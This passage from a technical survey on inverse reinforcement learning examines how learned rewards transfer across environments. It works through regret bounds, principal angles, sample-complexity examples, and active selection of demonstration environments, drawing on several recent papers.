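| $\{u,v,w\}$ | 5 | 4 | 7 |

Minimax regret picks $u$ from the smaller menu and $v$ from the larger one. Under $R_2$, adding $w$ raises the best attainable reward from 3 to 5, which increases the regret of choosing $u$. A single reward would have to rank $u$ above $v$ for one menu and $v$ above $u$ for the other. A reward that ranked them equally would permit both choices, but something else would have to break the tie differently in each menu.

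This reversal can occur within one environment. Suppose the agent first decides whether to take $w$ and, if it declines, then chooses between $u$ and $v$. At the start, the minimax-regret plan is to decline $w$ and take $v$. But if the agent recalculates regret after declining $w$, the minimax-regret choice is $u$, which would leave it 5 short of the best outcome originally available if $R_2$ is true. An agent that maximises a fixed reward has no reason to change its plan halfway.

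The problem remains when the agent can randomise. In $\{v,w\}$, the agent minimises its largest expected regret by choosing $v$ with probability $3/5$. A reward can make this mixture optimal only if it gives $v$ and $w$ the same value. In $\{u,v,w\}$, the best mixture is $u$ with probability $2/7$ and $v$ with probability $5/7$, which requires $u$ and $v$ to have the same value. A reward that makes both mixtures optimal must therefore give $u$, $v$ and $w$ the same value. With such a reward, the agent might always pick $w$ from the larger menu and have a regret of 7 if $R_1$ is true, whereas the best mixture limits its expected regret to $20/7$, or about 2.9.

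When a reward depends only on the current state, action and next state, any mixture of optimal actions in a state is also optimal. As *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* points out, no such reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. A designer who wants a particular mixture has to specify it separately or change the objective, for example by adding an entropy bonus.

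Maximin value has the same difficulty, for a different reason. The agent picks $x$ from $\{u,x\}$ because $x$ guarantees 2 and any chance of choosing $u$ lowers the expected reward under $R_2$. It also picks $x$ from $\{w,x\}$, because any chance of choosing $w$ lowers the expected reward under $R_1$. But in $\{u,w,x\}$, tossing a coin between $u$ and $w$ gives an expected reward of 3.5 under $R_1$ and 2.5 under $R_2$, which guarantees more than $x$. The best mixture chooses $u$ with probability $5/12$ and guarantees about 2.9. No single reward can rank $x$ above both $u$ and $w$ but below a mixture of them, because the mixture's value is a weighted average of theirs.

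A Bayesian with a fixed prior avoids all these conflicts because the mean reward ranks outcomes in the same order in every menu.

Using a single reward for a worst-case criterion doesn't always weaken the overall guarantee. Without randomising, an agent that repeats the calculation in each menu has a largest regret of 3 in $\{u,v\}$ and 4 in $\{u,v,w\}$. With a single reward that ranks $v$ first, the largest regret is 4 in both menus, so the worst case across them is the same. The guarantee does weaken for $\{v,w\}$ and $\{u,v,w\}$ when randomising is allowed. Repeating the calculation limits expected regret to 1.2 and about 2.9, while the best single reward without ties, which again ranks $v$ first, limits it only to 2 and 4. A designer who knows the target environments can make this comparison before deciding whether one reward is good enough.

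The conflict disappears if, in each target environment, a policy's regret is the same under every reward consistent with the experts' demonstrations. Planning with any of these rewards then gives zero regret under all of them. This holds for every possible target environment if the experts' environments pass the rank test.

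## How much transfer do finite demonstrations guarantee?

If two environments pass the rank test, a learner that knows both experts' policies exactly can determine the reward up to a constant. With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner can only estimate those policies, so the best it can do is find a reward under which both experts are nearly optimal. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that such a reward can be the exact opposite of the true one. In this section, experts are entropy-regularised unless stated otherwise, and values and regrets include the entropy bonus.

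### A reward that fits both experts and is backwards

The paper's counterexample uses the two environments with two states and two buttons that passed the rank test earlier. The buttons matter only in state 0 of the second environment, where pressing button 0 raises the probability of staying there by $\beta$. The true reward is 1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0, with $\gamma=0.9$ and $\lambda=1$. Suppose the learner recovers the negative of this reward, which is −1 in state 1 and 0 in state 0.

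In the first environment, the expert presses each button half the time, and an expert with the reversed reward would do the same. The true expert therefore has zero regret under the reversed reward.

In the second environment, only the choice in state 0 matters. With $\beta=0.1$, button 1 leads to state 1 with probability 0.75 and button 0 with probability 0.65. Being in state 1 rather than state 0 is worth about 1.05 to the expert, so button 1 is worth about $0.9\times0.1\times1.05\approx0.094$ more than button 0. The expert presses button 1 52.4% of the time, and an expert with the reversed reward would press it 47.6% of the time. Under the reversed reward, the true expert's regret is only about 0.013.

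In a third environment, the agent can never leave state 1. In state 0, button 0 keeps it there and button 1 moves it to state 1. (The paper's definition seems to contain a misprint, but this version reproduces the paper's figures.) If the agent is equally likely to start in either state, the best policy is worth about 16.20. An agent that plans with the reversed reward tries to stay out of state 1, so in state 0 it presses button 0 about 96% of the time. Its policy is worth 11.39, a loss of 4.81. This loss is nearly 400 times the regret that would have exposed the mistake in the second environment.

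More demonstrations do eventually expose it, but how many depends heavily on $\beta$. The last column below gives the number of presses in state 0 that the learner would typically have to see before the evidence favoured the true reward over its opposite by 20 to 1:

| $\beta$ | True expert presses button 1 | Reversed expert presses button 1 | Presses needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 50.2% | 49.8% | about 73,000 |
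| 0.1 | 52.4% | 47.6% | about 700 |
| 0.75 | 71% | 23% | about 6 |

All three pairs of environments pass the rank test.

### Angles between environments

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the rank test's yes-or-no result with a measure of how much the ambiguity in the reward function differs between two environments. In the example, the reward function has four values, one for each state and button, so it is a point in three-dimensional space if we ignore constants. Potential shaping in the first environment moves this point along a line, so the reward functions that fit the first expert exactly form a line through the true one. Those that fit the second expert exactly form another line through it. Passing the rank test means that the two lines cross only at the true reward function.

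With finite data, each expert's demonstrations only place the reward within a tube around a line, and a reward that nearly fits both experts can lie anywhere the tubes overlap. This overlap is hardly wider than the tubes if the lines cross at a right angle, but if they are almost parallel, it is so long that its ends are far from the true reward.

With $\beta=0.1$ the lines cross at an angle of 3.8°. The reversed reward lies on the first line, 2 away from the true reward, but it is only about 0.13 from the second line. With $\beta=0.75$ the angle is 36° and the reversed reward is about 1.2 from the second line.

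With more states, each line becomes a subspace, the $\mathcal{U}_T$ of the rank test, and we need several principal angles to describe how two subspaces lie relative to each other. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other. The second is the smallest angle between directions perpendicular to the first pair, and so on, which gives $|S|$ angles in all. The first is always zero because both subspaces contain the constants. The second is positive exactly when the environments pass the rank test, and in the example it is the angle between the two lines. The singular value decomposition gives all the angles.

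### From two environments to every other

To turn the picture into a guarantee, we need to relate regret to distance. Let $d_T(\hat R,R^*)$ be the distance between the learned and true rewards after we apply whatever shaping in $T$ brings them closest. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\,d_T(\hat R,R^*)^2\;\le\;\text{regret in }T\;\le\;\frac{1}{2\eta}\,d_T(\hat R,R^*)^2,$$

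where $\sigma$ and $\eta$ are positive constants. Both bounds hold for the expert's regret under $\hat R$ and for the agent's regret under $R^*$.

Their Theorem 3.10 follows in three steps. Suppose both experts have regret at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under $\hat R$. By the lower bound, $\hat R$ is within $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}$ of each expert's subspace of fitting rewards, which is the radius of the tubes. By trigonometry, the overlap of the tubes extends at most $\sqrt{2\hat\varepsilon/\sigma}\,/\sin(\theta_2/2)$ from the true reward, where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle. The upper bound then converts this distance back into regret, so $\hat R$ is transferable to every transition function on the same states and actions, to within

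$$\varepsilon=\frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}.$$

The factor $1/\sin^2(\theta_2/2)$ is 2 when the subspaces are as different as possible. In the example it is about 11 for $\beta=0.75$, about 900 for $\beta=0.1$ and about 98,000 for $\beta=0.01$, so from $\beta=0.1$ to $\beta=0.01$ it grows in the same proportion as the number of presses needed.

The other two constants are much worse. Write $H=1/(1-\gamma)$ for the effective horizon, $B$ for the largest reward allowed, $D$ for the largest distance between two allowed rewards, and $\nu_{\min}$ for the smallest share of discounted time that any policy spends in any state. For the ordinary (Shannon) entropy used so far, with $\lambda<D$, the guarantee is

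$$\varepsilon=\frac{2H^2D\,|S|\,|A|^{2+H}\,e^{2BH/\lambda}}{\nu_{\min}^2\,\lambda\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}\;\hat\varepsilon.$$

The horizon appears in two exponents. If rewards lie between −1 and 1, the two-state example with $\beta=0.1$ has $H=10$, $D=4$ and $\nu_{\min}=0.05$, and the fraction is about $10^{21}$. No realistic amount of data could make $\hat\varepsilon$ small enough to compensate. The reversed reward turned a regret of 0.013 into a loss of 4.81, a factor of a few hundred, so the bound looks extremely loose here. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour present the theorem as a sufficient condition for the worst case and leave open how far the constants can be improved.

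The exponential does reflect a real lack of evidence about actions the expert rarely takes. An expert with $\lambda=1$ choosing between two actions takes one that is worth 10 less about once in 22,000 choices. Demonstrations therefore contain almost no evidence about how bad that action is, but its reward may matter a great deal in a different environment. If the expert's taste for variety follows the Tsallis entropy instead, a different measure of spread, it takes the same action about once in 120 choices. The factor in the corresponding guarantee grows only as a power of the horizon, although it is still about $10^{15}$ in the example. A designer can't choose the better guarantee, because which entropy applies depends on the expert.

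For more than two experts, the theorem uses only the pair of environments with the largest second angle, so it can miss information that comes only from combining several environments. At the junction, no two layouts determine the reward up to a constant, but three suitable layouts do. The theorem gives no guarantee even for those three, because the second angle is zero for every pair.

### From one environment to its neighbours

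A reward learned from a single expert can't transfer exactly to every nearby environment, but it can transfer approximately. In Theorem 3.11, the expert works in $T_1$ and has regret at most $\hat\varepsilon$ under $\hat R$. The agent's regret in a target environment $T$ is then at most

$$\frac{2}{\eta}\max\Big\{\frac{2\hat\varepsilon}{\sigma},\;D^2\sin^2\theta_{\max}(T_1,T)\Big\},$$

where $\theta_{\max}$ is the largest principal angle between the two environments. The learned reward may be far from the true one along the expert's subspace. If the target's subspace points in nearly the same directions, almost all of that error is harmless shaping in the target too, and only a fraction $\sin\theta_{\max}$ of it affects behaviour.

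Two experts should therefore work in environments that differ as much as possible, while a single expert should work in one that resembles the target. More demonstrations reduce the first term in the maximum but not the second. In the two-state example, even unlimited demonstrations from the first environment would guarantee a loss of at most 1 only in targets within about 0.07° of that environment. A target like the second environment meets this condition only if $\beta$ is at most about 0.002.

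A small change in the transition probabilities always produces small angles, but the angles can also be small when the probabilities aren't similar. Suppose that, whichever button the agent presses, the next state is 0 with probability 0.75 in one environment and 0.25 in another. The angle is zero. The agent can't influence where it goes in either environment, so any reward that fits an expert in one is equally good in the other.

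### The windy grid

Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour tested their results on a six-by-six grid with four moves and a wind that sometimes pushes the agent one square further. One expert worked in a north wind and the other in an east wind, with the same probability of a push in both: 0.01, 0.1, 0.5 or 1. The learner saw between 1,000 and 1,000,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each. The researchers repeated this for ten random true rewards and tested the learned rewards in two new environments. One had a south wind that always blew. The other had no wind, but each move went 90 degrees clockwise from the direction pressed, so pressing right moved the agent down.

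The second principal angle grew with the strength of the wind. The learned reward came closer to the true one as the angle and the number of demonstrations grew. Stronger winds during the demonstrations also led to less regret in both new environments, and the effect was larger where the moves had changed direction. We would expect this from the junction, where a shaped reward did harm because the same action led somewhere else.

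The learner needed a lot of data for such a small task. A reward on this grid has only 144 numbers, but the largest data sets contained 100 million choices by each expert. The researchers attribute this to overfitting, because the method is designed to match exactly how often each expert happened to visit each square and take each action. They suggest describing the reward with fewer numbers.

### Faster rates

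The analysis of the multi-expert algorithm requires a number of demonstrations proportional to $1/\hat\varepsilon^2$. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves a faster rate for a single expert when rewards are weighted sums of $d$ known features. Once the number of demonstrations $n$ is large enough, the expert's regret under the learned reward falls in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$, so making the regret ten times smaller takes ten times as many demonstrations instead of a hundred.

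The improvement comes from the curvature of the function that the learner minimises. With $n$ demonstrations, the estimate of the expert's average features is off by about $1/\sqrt n$, which moves the function's minimum by a similar amount. Near the minimum, the function rises with the square of the distance, so the extra regret is about $1/n$. The main technical step is to show that the curvature can't change too quickly near the minimum. The paper also proves that when outcomes are deterministic and the model is correct, no method can estimate the weights at a faster rate, even if it is given approximate weights to start from. With random outcomes, it remains open whether any practical method achieves the best possible rate.

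These results measure errors in the weights by the function's curvature, so a large error in a direction where the function is nearly flat adds little to the measured error. In the two-state example, the function is completely flat between the true reward and its opposite in the first environment, and almost flat in the second. The faster rate therefore doesn't remove the counterexample, and the paper has no theorem about new environments.

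Villin and colleagues extend the faster rate to several environments, for a learner that chooses which environments its demonstrations come from. After an initial phase, their bound on regret in any target environment has two parts. One shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/N$, where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations. The other is a bias that depends on how sensitive the target's optimal policy is to parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal. At the junction, for example, no number of demonstrations from the first two layouts would reduce the bias in a target where the agent can stay at the junction. Unlike the earlier guarantees, theirs doesn't require every policy to visit every state. But the initial phase lasts longer when some part of the reward has little effect on the experts' behaviour, so nearly parallel environments still require many demonstrations.

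Their experiments suggest that transfer is much easier in practice than the worst-case constants imply. In random environments with 20 states and 5 actions, they compared 100 demonstrations from one environment with ten from each of ten environments, and tested the learned rewards in 1,000 new environments. When the ten environments all differed strongly, the largest regret was 0.18 with one demonstration environment and 0.03 with ten. When some of the ten were similar and others were not, it was 0.24 with one and 0.20 with ten.

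### One demonstration environment and a known target

Sometimes the designer has demonstrations from only one environment but knows which environment is the target and has data from it. *Reward Transfer from Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hao, van der Laan and colleagues, 2026) analyses this case. The two environments may differ in dynamics, discount factor and $\lambda$. The target data record which states followed which actions, but contain no rewards and need not come from an expert.

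Demonstrations from one expert leave a function of the state undetermined, one number for each state. Hao and colleagues supply these numbers by assuming that the designer knows the average reward of some reference policy in each state. In a medical problem, for example, the designer might fix the reward of giving no treatment. If the assumed values are wrong, the learned reward contains shaping that may be harmful in the target environment, and more data won't correct it.

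The obvious method is sequential. The learner estimates the reward from the demonstrations, treats it as correct, and plans in the target. Three errors then affect the result to first order, meaning in proportion to their size rather than to its square:

- errors in the estimated dynamics of the demonstration environment
- errors in the estimated dynamics of the target
- whatever remains unsolved in the equation for the reward, because the fitting procedure did not satisfy it exactly

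The coupled method solves the equations for both environments together, which removes the third error to first order. Suppose, for example, that the first equation is $q=1+0.9q$, whose solution is 10, but the fitting procedure stops at 9.5. The sequential method passes on the error of 0.5. At 9.5, the right side of the equation is 9.55, so the two sides differ by 0.05. Dividing this by $1-0.9$ gives 0.5, the missing amount. Solving the equations jointly in effect adds this correction to the target equation. The correction doesn't fix the 0.9 if the learner has estimated it wrongly, so errors in the dynamics remain.

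For both methods, Hao and colleagues bound the squared error in the target's action values by a sum of terms proportional to $1/\sqrt{n_1}$ and $1/\sqrt{n_2}$, where $n_1$ and $n_2$ are the numbers of observed transitions in the two environments. Regret is at most a constant times the unsquared error, so halving the bound on regret takes sixteen times as much data from both environments. The constant is larger when the horizon is longer, when $\lambda$ in the target is small, or when the best target policy takes some actions very rarely. For the coupled method, the demonstrations must also cover the states and actions that the best target policy uses. The main analysis treats the expert's policy as known, so it omits the error in estimating that policy, which caused the problem in the two-state example.

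They compared the methods in a simulator of sepsis treatment with 128 patient states and 8 combinations of treatments, using altered patient dynamics as the target. With 2,500 demonstration episodes, 25,000 target episodes and the smallest $\lambda$, the results were:

| | Sequential | Coupled |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in action values | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Squared error in state values | 83 | 6.7 |
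| Regret | 0.171 | 0.168 |

Coupling made the value estimates far more accurate but hardly changed how well the policy performed. Much of the error it removed had probably raised the value of every treatment by the same amount, which doesn't change which treatment looks best. Coupling is therefore more useful for predicting how patients will do than for choosing a treatment.

A third method started from the sequential solution and learned a joint correction to it. The error in its reward was more than three times that of the sequential method, but its regret was also 0.168. A reward with lower average squared error therefore doesn't necessarily transfer better.

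### When the expert does not fit the model

All these guarantees assume that the experts behave as the model predicts. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour also consider experts who deviate from the model. Let $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ be the largest difference, under any allowed reward, between the value of an expert's actual policy and the value of the policy the model predicts for that expert. With $K$ experts, the guarantees still hold if we replace $\hat\varepsilon$ with $\hat\varepsilon+2K\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. More demonstrations reduce $\hat\varepsilon$ but not $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$. Since the theorem multiplies the sum by its very large constant, even a tiny deviation makes the guarantee vacuous. Villin and colleagues similarly find an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

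The danger also arises in the two-state example, so it is not just an artefact of the constants. With $\beta=0.1$, the true expert should press button 0 47.6% of the time in state 0. If a slight habit of pressing that button raised the figure to 52.4%, the expert would behave exactly like one with the reversed reward. Even with unlimited demonstrations, the learner would then infer that the expert wants to avoid state 1. With $\beta=0.75$, the habit would have to raise the figure from 29% to 77% to have the same effect. Demonstration environments that differ strongly therefore protect against errors in the behaviour model as well as a shortage of data.

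A learner can also drop the behaviour model and assume only that each demonstrator's regret stays within a declared limit. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* does this for several demonstrators in one environment. The learner keeps every reward under which all of them stay within their limits.

Even a poor demonstrator can be informative. In the menu $\{u,w\}$ from the four-outcome example, someone who picks $w$ has regret 7 under $R_1$ and 0 under $R_2$. If we assume only that this person's regret is at most 6, we can rule out $R_1$. But if $R_1$ is the true reward, the limit of 6 is too low and we discard the true reward.

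The paper gives two conditions under which the truly optimal policy has little regret for every remaining reward. The first is that some weighted average of the demonstrators' state-action visiting frequencies is close to the optimal policy's. If these frequencies differ by 0.1 in total and the average declared limit is 0.02, the optimal policy's regret is at most 0.12 for every remaining reward. This bound applies when rewards are nonnegative and sum to 1 over all states and actions.

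The second condition requires that, for every seriously wrong reward, some demonstrator has a nearly exact declared limit and would exceed it under that reward. No demonstrator has to be close to optimal. The paper also constructs data for which the first condition guarantees an arbitrarily small error, while the error of standard maximum-entropy and ranking methods doesn't shrink.

None of this guarantees transfer, because the paper covers only one environment. The limits could serve as constraints in several environments at once, as in Lazzati and Metelli's Rob-ReL, but there is then no comparable bound on the regret in a new environment.

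### Why optimal experts are harder to learn from

The first step in the proof of Theorem 3.10 is that if the expert is nearly optimal under a reward, that reward is close to the true one, up to shaping. This step fails for an expert who simply takes the best action, because the rewards that fit such an expert exactly form a cone instead of a line. The overlap of two cones can stay wide no matter how many demonstrations the learner collects.

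For example, suppose the expert chooses between a certain outcome worth somewhere between 0 and 1 and a gamble that pays 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 otherwise. If an optimal expert takes the certain outcome, we learn that it is worth at least 0.5, and seeing the same choice repeated adds no information. If a noisy expert with $c=1$ takes the certain outcome 57% of the time, we can infer that it is worth about 0.8. With only the optimal expert's choices, the best single guess is 0.75, and an agent that uses this guess can lose up to 0.25 when the gamble has different odds.

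The upper bound on regret doesn't depend on noise in the same way. If the learned reward is close to the true one, up to shaping in the target, the agent's regret is small even when neither the agent nor the expert is noisy. But learning a reward that close is difficult. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour expect that comparable guarantees would need either a smaller class of rewards, such as those that depend only on the state, or specific assumptions about the feasible sets.

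An expert who is only slightly noisy is nearly as hard to learn from as an optimal one. In the guarantee for Shannon entropy, reducing $\lambda$ from 1 to 0.1 raises the factor in the two-state example from $e^{20}$ to $e^{200}$. As the expert becomes more reliable, repeated demonstrations in the same environments reveal less about how much it prefers one action to another. Changing the gamble's odds would reveal more. If the optimal expert still prefers the certain outcome when the gamble succeeds with probability 0.75, that certain outcome must be worth at least 0.75.

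## In which environments should the expert be asked to demonstrate?

Raising the gamble's chance of success from 0.5 to 0.75 taught the learner more than watching the same choice again. If the learner can keep adjusting that chance, it can find the value of the certain outcome by binary search. It sets the chance to the midpoint of the values still possible, and an optimal expert's choice then rules out half of them. Seven choices narrow the range from a width of 1 to less than 0.01. If the chance stays at 0.5, the first choice halves the range and later choices don't narrow it any further.

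Amin, Jiang and Singh (2017), in *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, run this search in every state at once. Their expert has the same private reward in every task, and each task adds its own reward, which the agent knows. For a driver, the private reward might cover courtesy to other road users, and the task reward might be for parking in a particular space. In the tasks the agent designs, the expert chooses in every state between staying there forever and moving to a reference state where the total reward is zero. The expert stays if the state's private and task rewards add up to more than zero, so by changing the task rewards the agent can halve the range of possible private rewards for every state with each demonstration.

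The number of demonstrations therefore grows with $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ and doesn't depend on the number of states. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, seven demonstrations determine all of them to within 0.01. But each demonstration here shows what the expert would do from every state, so with 100 states it contains 99 separate choices. The agent must also be able to build any task. Amin and colleagues note that a slightly more complicated version works by changing only the environment, without task rewards.

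### When the agent cannot choose

In another setting, the agent cannot choose its tasks, and an adversary may choose them. The agent proposes a policy for each task. If the policy loses more than $\varepsilon$, this counts as a mistake and the human demonstrates the right behaviour.

The agent keeps an ellipsoid of possible rewards and plans with the reward at its centre. After a mistake, it knows that the human's policy is better than its own under the true reward. This rules out half the ellipsoid, and the agent draws a new, smaller one around the other half. With $d$ unknown numbers in the reward, the agent makes at most

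$$2d(d+1)\ln\frac{4\sqrt d}{\varepsilon}$$

mistakes, however long the sequence of tasks. For $d=10$ and $\varepsilon=0.01$, that is about 1,600. Amin and colleagues also prove that an adversary can force any algorithm to make a number of mistakes proportional to $d\log(1/\varepsilon)$, so some dependence on $d$ is unavoidable when the agent doesn't choose the tasks.

These bounds don't guarantee that the agent learns the reward. If the same task comes up every day, the agent copies the first demonstration, makes no more mistakes and learns nothing else. But if no possible task could still lead the agent into a mistake, its estimate must be within $\varepsilon$ of the true reward.

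In a version for single trajectories, the human has to watch the agent, stop it at the first clearly bad action, and demonstrate from that state onwards. A demonstration from the beginning might never reach the state where the agent went wrong.

### Asking where the current estimate would do worst

In Amin and colleagues' setting, the agent learns from its mistakes. A learner that can choose environments could therefore look for those where it expects to make the most costly ones. Kleine Buening and colleagues turn this into a rule, using the maximin Bayesian regret defined earlier:

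$$T_{k+1}\in\arg\max_{T\in\mathcal{T}}\;\min_{\pi}\;\mathrm{BR}_{P_k}(T,\pi),$$

where $P_k$ is the posterior after $k$ rounds. Their algorithm ED-BIRL (Environment Design for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning) repeats four steps:

1. Sample rewards from the posterior.
2. In each available environment, plan with the mean of the samples and work out the resulting policy's average regret over them.
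3. Ask the expert to demonstrate in the environment where this regret is highest.
4. Add the demonstration to the data.

In the four-outcome example, suppose that $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equally likely and the learner can offer the expert any of three menus:

| Menu | Choice under the mean reward | Bayesian regret | Optimal expert's choice if $R_1$ is true | Optimal expert's choice if $R_2$ is true |
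|---|---|---|---|---|
| $\{v,x\}$ | $v$ | 0 | $v$ | $v$ |
| $\{u,v\}$ | $u$ | 1.5 | $u$ | $v$ |
| $\{u,v,w\}$ | $u$ | 2.5 | $u$ | $w$ |

The learner offers $\{u,v,w\}$, and the expert's choice reveals the true reward. The menu $\{u,v\}$ would also have revealed it, but $\{v,x\}$ would have revealed nothing. This connection between regret and information holds generally for an optimal expert. If the regret is positive, no single policy is best under all the candidate rewards, so the expert's behavior must depend on which one is true. Once the regret is zero in every available environment, maximizing the mean reward is optimal in all of them, as long as the posterior doesn't rule out the true reward.

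In a maze, the learner can create regret by moving walls. Kleine Buening and colleagues give an example with two candidate rewards that have probabilities of 0.3 and 0.7. In one layout, a single route of six steps is best under both, so the regret is zero. In another, the more likely reward is still six steps away, but reaching the other takes a separate route of twelve steps. The agent's best plan is to take the shorter route, which earns nothing if the less likely candidate is true. With $\gamma=0.9$, the regret is $0.3\times0.9^{12}$, or about 0.085, so the learner chooses the second layout.

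### Searching for the worst environment

Checking every environment is impossible if the learner can combine changes freely. In one of the paper's experiments, the learner could choose among 15 sets of transition probabilities in each of 50 states, which gives about $10^{59}$ environments. Extended value iteration searches such a set one state at a time. It keeps a value function $V_R$ for each sampled reward and another, $V_{\bar R}$, for their mean. In each state it picks

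$$T_s\in\arg\max_{T_s\in\mathcal{T}_s}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{R}\big[\max_a T_{s,a}^{\top}V_R\big]-\max_b T_{s,b}^{\top}V_{\bar R}\Big\}.$$

The first term is the value that an agent that knew the reward would expect from its next state, and the second is the value that an agent planning with the mean would expect. After each choice, the algorithm updates all the value functions for that state in the usual way. It sweeps through the states until the values settle, and each sweep compares only 750 options.

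The result is approximate. For example, raising the regret in one room of a maze achieves nothing if the change also makes every candidate's best policy avoid that room.

For continuous tasks, the learner has only simulators and no posterior. ED-AIRL replaces the posterior with a list of equally weighted rewards $R_1,\dots,R_k$, each learned by ordinary AIRL from one environment's demonstrations. It replaces the posterior mean with the joint estimate from AIRL-ME. It then chooses the next environment as the one where the joint estimate does worst, on average, compared with the rewards on the list.

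This list is a poor substitute for a posterior. A reward learned from the first environment keeps its full weight even if demonstrations from the second environment rule it out. The rewards also have no common scale, so Kleine Buening and colleagues normalise each one by its minimum and maximum, which is one of the arbitrary conventions discussed earlier.

### Does choosing beat picking at random?

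One test of ED-BIRL used mazes with three goals and strips of lava. The learner saw two demonstrations in each maze it chose, and after three mazes it had found all three goals and the lava. A learner given one fixed maze or three random ones missed some of the goals. In a second layout, ED-BIRL again found every goal, along with some of the lava, while random mazes hadn't revealed all three goals after eight rounds. In most random layouts, the expert walked to the same goal as before. These results are pictures of individual runs, so they don't measure how reliable the method is.

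Kleine Buening and colleagues also averaged results over five randomly generated problems with 50 states and 4 actions, testing the learned rewards in 500 new environments each time. ED-BIRL had lower regret throughout the ten rounds than choosing environments at random or keeping one fixed. It even did slightly better in the original environment than a learner that had seen the expert only there.

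The continuous tasks were a maze and four simulated robots. For each task, the learner could choose from 20 demonstration environments, and the researchers tested the result in ten others. All methods saw 50 demonstrations. Two of the baselines imitate the expert in a single environment: behavioural cloning learns to predict the expert's actions, and generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL) trains a policy until a classifier can't tell its behaviour from the expert's. The table gives average scores in the test environments, where 0 is a random policy and 100 is the expert:

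| | Maze | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Swimmer | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ED-AIRL, environments chosen by regret | 71 | 52 | 35 | 69 | −86 |
| AIRL-ME, environments chosen at random | 53 | 56 | 40 | 53 | −95 |
| AIRL, one environment | 52 | 34 | 16 | 44 | −97 |
| RIME, environments chosen at random | −52 | 53 | −11 | −4 | −45 |
| GAIL, one environment | 17 | 34 | −6 | 110 | 75 |
| Behavioural cloning, one environment | 22 | 27 | −14 | 130 | 69 |

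(The paper gives two figures for behavioural cloning on Hopper, 27 and −6. The second seems to be a copying error.)

Random selection did slightly better than ED-AIRL on Hopper and HalfCheetah, and ED-AIRL did better on the other three tasks, but no difference on any task exceeded about 1.5 times its standard error. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, nearly all the improvement over ordinary AIRL came from having several environments, regardless of how the learner chose them. To save computing time, ED-AIRL compared only five randomly drawn candidates per round for the robots and ten for the maze, which may have limited its advantage.

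The maze gives the best evidence for choosing environments rather than selecting them at random. ED-AIRL's lower-quartile score there was 52, against 30 for random selection, so it did better in difficult layouts as well as on average. Adding demonstrations from the original maze hardly improved ordinary AIRL. The expert had always collected the three targets from right to left, and AIRL learned a reward for that order. If a wall blocked the right-hand target, the learned reward penalised collecting the others. The reward learned by ED-AIRL didn't depend on the order. Over five runs, ED-AIRL consistently avoided layouts similar to the original, as well as a layout in which the agent couldn't move.

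Plain imitation won easily on Swimmer, where the expert's policy worked well under every change to gravity and body shape. It also won on Ant, where every reward-learning method scored below a random policy. AIRL has failed before on the standard version of Ant, and choosing environments well can't help much if the learner can't infer a usable reward from the demonstrations.

### Curvature as information

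Villin and colleagues replace the average over candidate rewards with a calculation around a single reward estimate. They aim to minimise the largest regret over the available environments under the true reward. They assume that the expert is entropy-regularised with a known weight on entropy, and that the reward is a weighted sum of known features.

The rule depends on the curvature of the expert's optimal value as a function of the reward. If an expert with $\lambda=1$ chooses between two outcomes and picks the better one with probability $p$, the curvature with respect to the gap between their rewards is $p(1-p)$. This is about 0.20 for a gap of 1, as between $v$ and $x$. It falls to about 0.018 for a gap of 4, as between $u$ and $v$ under $R_1$, because the expert almost always picks the better outcome.

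Curvature determines how much each demonstration reveals. Estimating a gap of 1 with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 510 choices, and estimating a gap of 4 with the same standard error takes about 5,700. Curvature also determines how much an error matters, because misjudging the gap by a small amount $\delta$ causes a loss of about $\tfrac12p(1-p)\delta^2$. In a single menu the two effects cancel, so after $n$ choices, with $n$ large, the expected loss in that menu is about $1/(2n)$ whatever the gap.

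They don't cancel when the agent works in a different environment. Suppose the expert has demonstrated only in $\{u,v\}$, where the gap is 4, and in the target environment $v$ comes with an extra that the learner knows is worth 4. The two options are then nearly equal in value and the curvature is 0.25, so the expected loss is about 14 times as large as in $\{u,v\}$. The learner should therefore ask for demonstrations in the target environment.

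With many reward parameters, the curvature in environment $T$ is a matrix $H_T$. The accumulated information $H_k$ is the sum of these matrices over all the environments demonstrated so far. Villin and colleagues define the information gain of $T$ as the largest ratio of the two over all directions $z$ that the available environments reveal:

$$g_k(T)=\max_{z}\frac{z^{\top}H_T\,z}{z^{\top}H_k\,z}.$$

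They prove that the regret in $T$ is at most $g_k(T)$ times a factor that is the same for every environment. The learner asks the expert to demonstrate in the environment where the gain is largest. The demonstration lowers the gain there and in every environment that depends on the same parts of the reward. In their experiments they use a variant that accounts for all directions, because it performed best.

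The true curvature depends on the true reward, so the learner has to use its estimate. If it wrongly estimated that $u$ and $v$ were equally good, it would overestimate the information in each choice between them by a factor of 14. The method therefore starts with a warm-up phase that cycles through the environments, and only then begins to select them actively.

After the warm-up, the bound on regret in the available environments is roughly proportional to $d_\star d_U/N$, where $N$ is the total number of demonstrations, $d_U$ is the number of independent reward directions that the environments together reveal, and $d_\star$ compares the randomness of the demonstrations with the information they carry. When outcomes are deterministic, $d_\star$ is proportional to $d_U$, so the bound grows with the square of $d_U$. The number of environments affects only the length of the warm-up. If demonstrations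 always cycle through the environments instead, the corresponding bound has the same $d_\star$ but replaces $d_U$ with the number of environments. Active selection therefore has the better guarantee only if there are more environments than reward directions. That was probably not the case in the paper's experiments, which used at most 100 environments and rewards with 100 or 245 parameters, so the guarantee doesn't explain the improvements below.

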